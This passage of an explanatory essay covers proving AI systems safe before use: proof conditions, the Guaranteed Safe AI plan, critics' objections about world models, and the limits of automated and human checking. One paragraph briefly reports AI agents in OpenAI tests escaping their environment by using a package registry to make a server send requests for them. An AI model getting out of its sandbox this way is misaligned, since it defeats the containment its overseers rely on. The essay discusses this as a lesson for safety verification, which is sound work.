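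Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that they can prove it safe before it is used, rather than build it first and look for a proof later. Engineers can then run two loops, one searching for a harmful input and the other for a proof of safety. If either succeeds, they know whether the system is safe. If both fail, they can simplify the program until one succeeds, which a buyer of a finished program can't do.

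### Where the remaining risk lies

According to Kang and Kim, a proof of safety still depends on four conditions. The checker must be sound, the axioms must not contradict each other, the specification must express what people mean by safety, and the model of the system must match the real one.

The condition on the axioms is probably the least worrying. Consistent axioms never yield a false proof of safety. If a program had been proved safe but some input made it cause harm, running it on that input would be a finite calculation, so the same axioms would also prove that the harm occurs, contradicting the proof of safety. Gödel showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency, but mathematicians have studied the question for about a century, and one set of axioms can serve for every program.

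Each time, someone must justify anew that the model matches the real system. In its tests before July, OpenAI treated the package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the registry also let the agents make a server send requests on their behalf. If OpenAI had proved the environment safe using the simpler description, the proof would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped the environment.

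### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for using proofs in this way. The plan has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach directed by Dalrymple.

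For the pump, the world model would describe how a child's body absorbs and clears the drug, and the specification would limit the drug's concentration in the blood. This limit is closer to what the doctor wants than a limit on milligrams, but it is harder to justify because the proof depends on claims about the child's kidneys as well as arithmetic.

Andrew Dickson makes this his main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and he argues that nobody has models of bodies, societies or other complicated parts of the world accurate enough to turn such proofs into strong guarantees about the most serious dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative and doubt that anyone can yet understand learned systems well enough.

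Their objection is stronger against a proof about the whole network than against a proof about a single output. The hospital can verify the pump program without understanding the language model that wrote it. Dickson's objection applies to both kinds of proof, since both require a model of the world.

Defenders can reply that a world model doesn't have to be accurate if it is pessimistic. The pump's model could assume that the body never clears the drug. The real concentration would then always be below the calculated one, and the proof would hold for every child. But the pump would soon have to stop giving a drug that the child still needs. A more precise model would permit more treatment but require more evidence. For a braking car, engineers can find a reasonable compromise because only a few physical quantities matter. Nobody has a comparable model for proving that a chatbot's advice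 will never lead anyone to harm, or even an agreed specification of harm.

### Easy to check and hard to produce

The loop works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, a weekly schedule for 20 nurses gives each nurse one of three shifts or the day off, every day. There are 4¹⁴⁰ possible schedules, or about 2 × 10⁸⁴, so finding one that satisfies all the rules can be hard. To check a proposed schedule, a program only has to count the nurses on 21 shifts and make sure nobody works a morning shift straight after a night shift.

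Even here, the checker needs different evidence for different claims. A single valid schedule shows that the rules can be satisfied. Showing that no valid schedule has less overtime requires a separate proof, because that claim covers every other valid schedule.

| Output | What a program can check | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the statement is the one people meant |
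| Program with a proof | Whether it meets its specification | Whether the specification covers every hazard |
| Nurses' schedule | Every staffing rule | Whether a better schedule exists |
| Drug dose | Whether it is within the limit | Whether the patient needs this drug |
| Aircraft design | How it performs in a simulator | Whether the simulator suits an unusual shape |
| Diagnosis from an image | Whether it conflicts with known facts about the patient | Whether the patient has the disease |

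Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a learned system can propose designs too original for the available tools to check reliably. For example, a simulator may give wrong results for an asymmetric aeroplane. They add that strategies for real-world situations often have no reliable checking tool, so the only automatic check before acting on one may be a second AI system.

Diagnosis often has the same problem. Checking from the image alone whether it shows a tumour takes the same skill as finding the tumour, so the checker would have to be another network or a person. Doctors can confirm some diagnoses with a further test, such as a biopsy, but that is a new observation and can itself be wrong.

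People are much less dependable checkers than a kernel. Bloomfield and Rushby note that human supervisors tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely. Supervisors can also stick to a wrong diagnosis despite good evidence against it. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots were used to earlier versions of the plane, in which the cabin's air supply was linked to the right engine, so they blamed that engine and shut it down. Several instruments correctly pointed to the left engine, as did passengers and flight attendants. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash.

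The time available also limits the loop, even when the output is easy to check. If the checker rejects every proposal, mathematicians can wait for a better one, and a hospital can reuse last week's schedule. But a surgical robot in mid-operation needs a safe default action, which sometimes doesn't exist.
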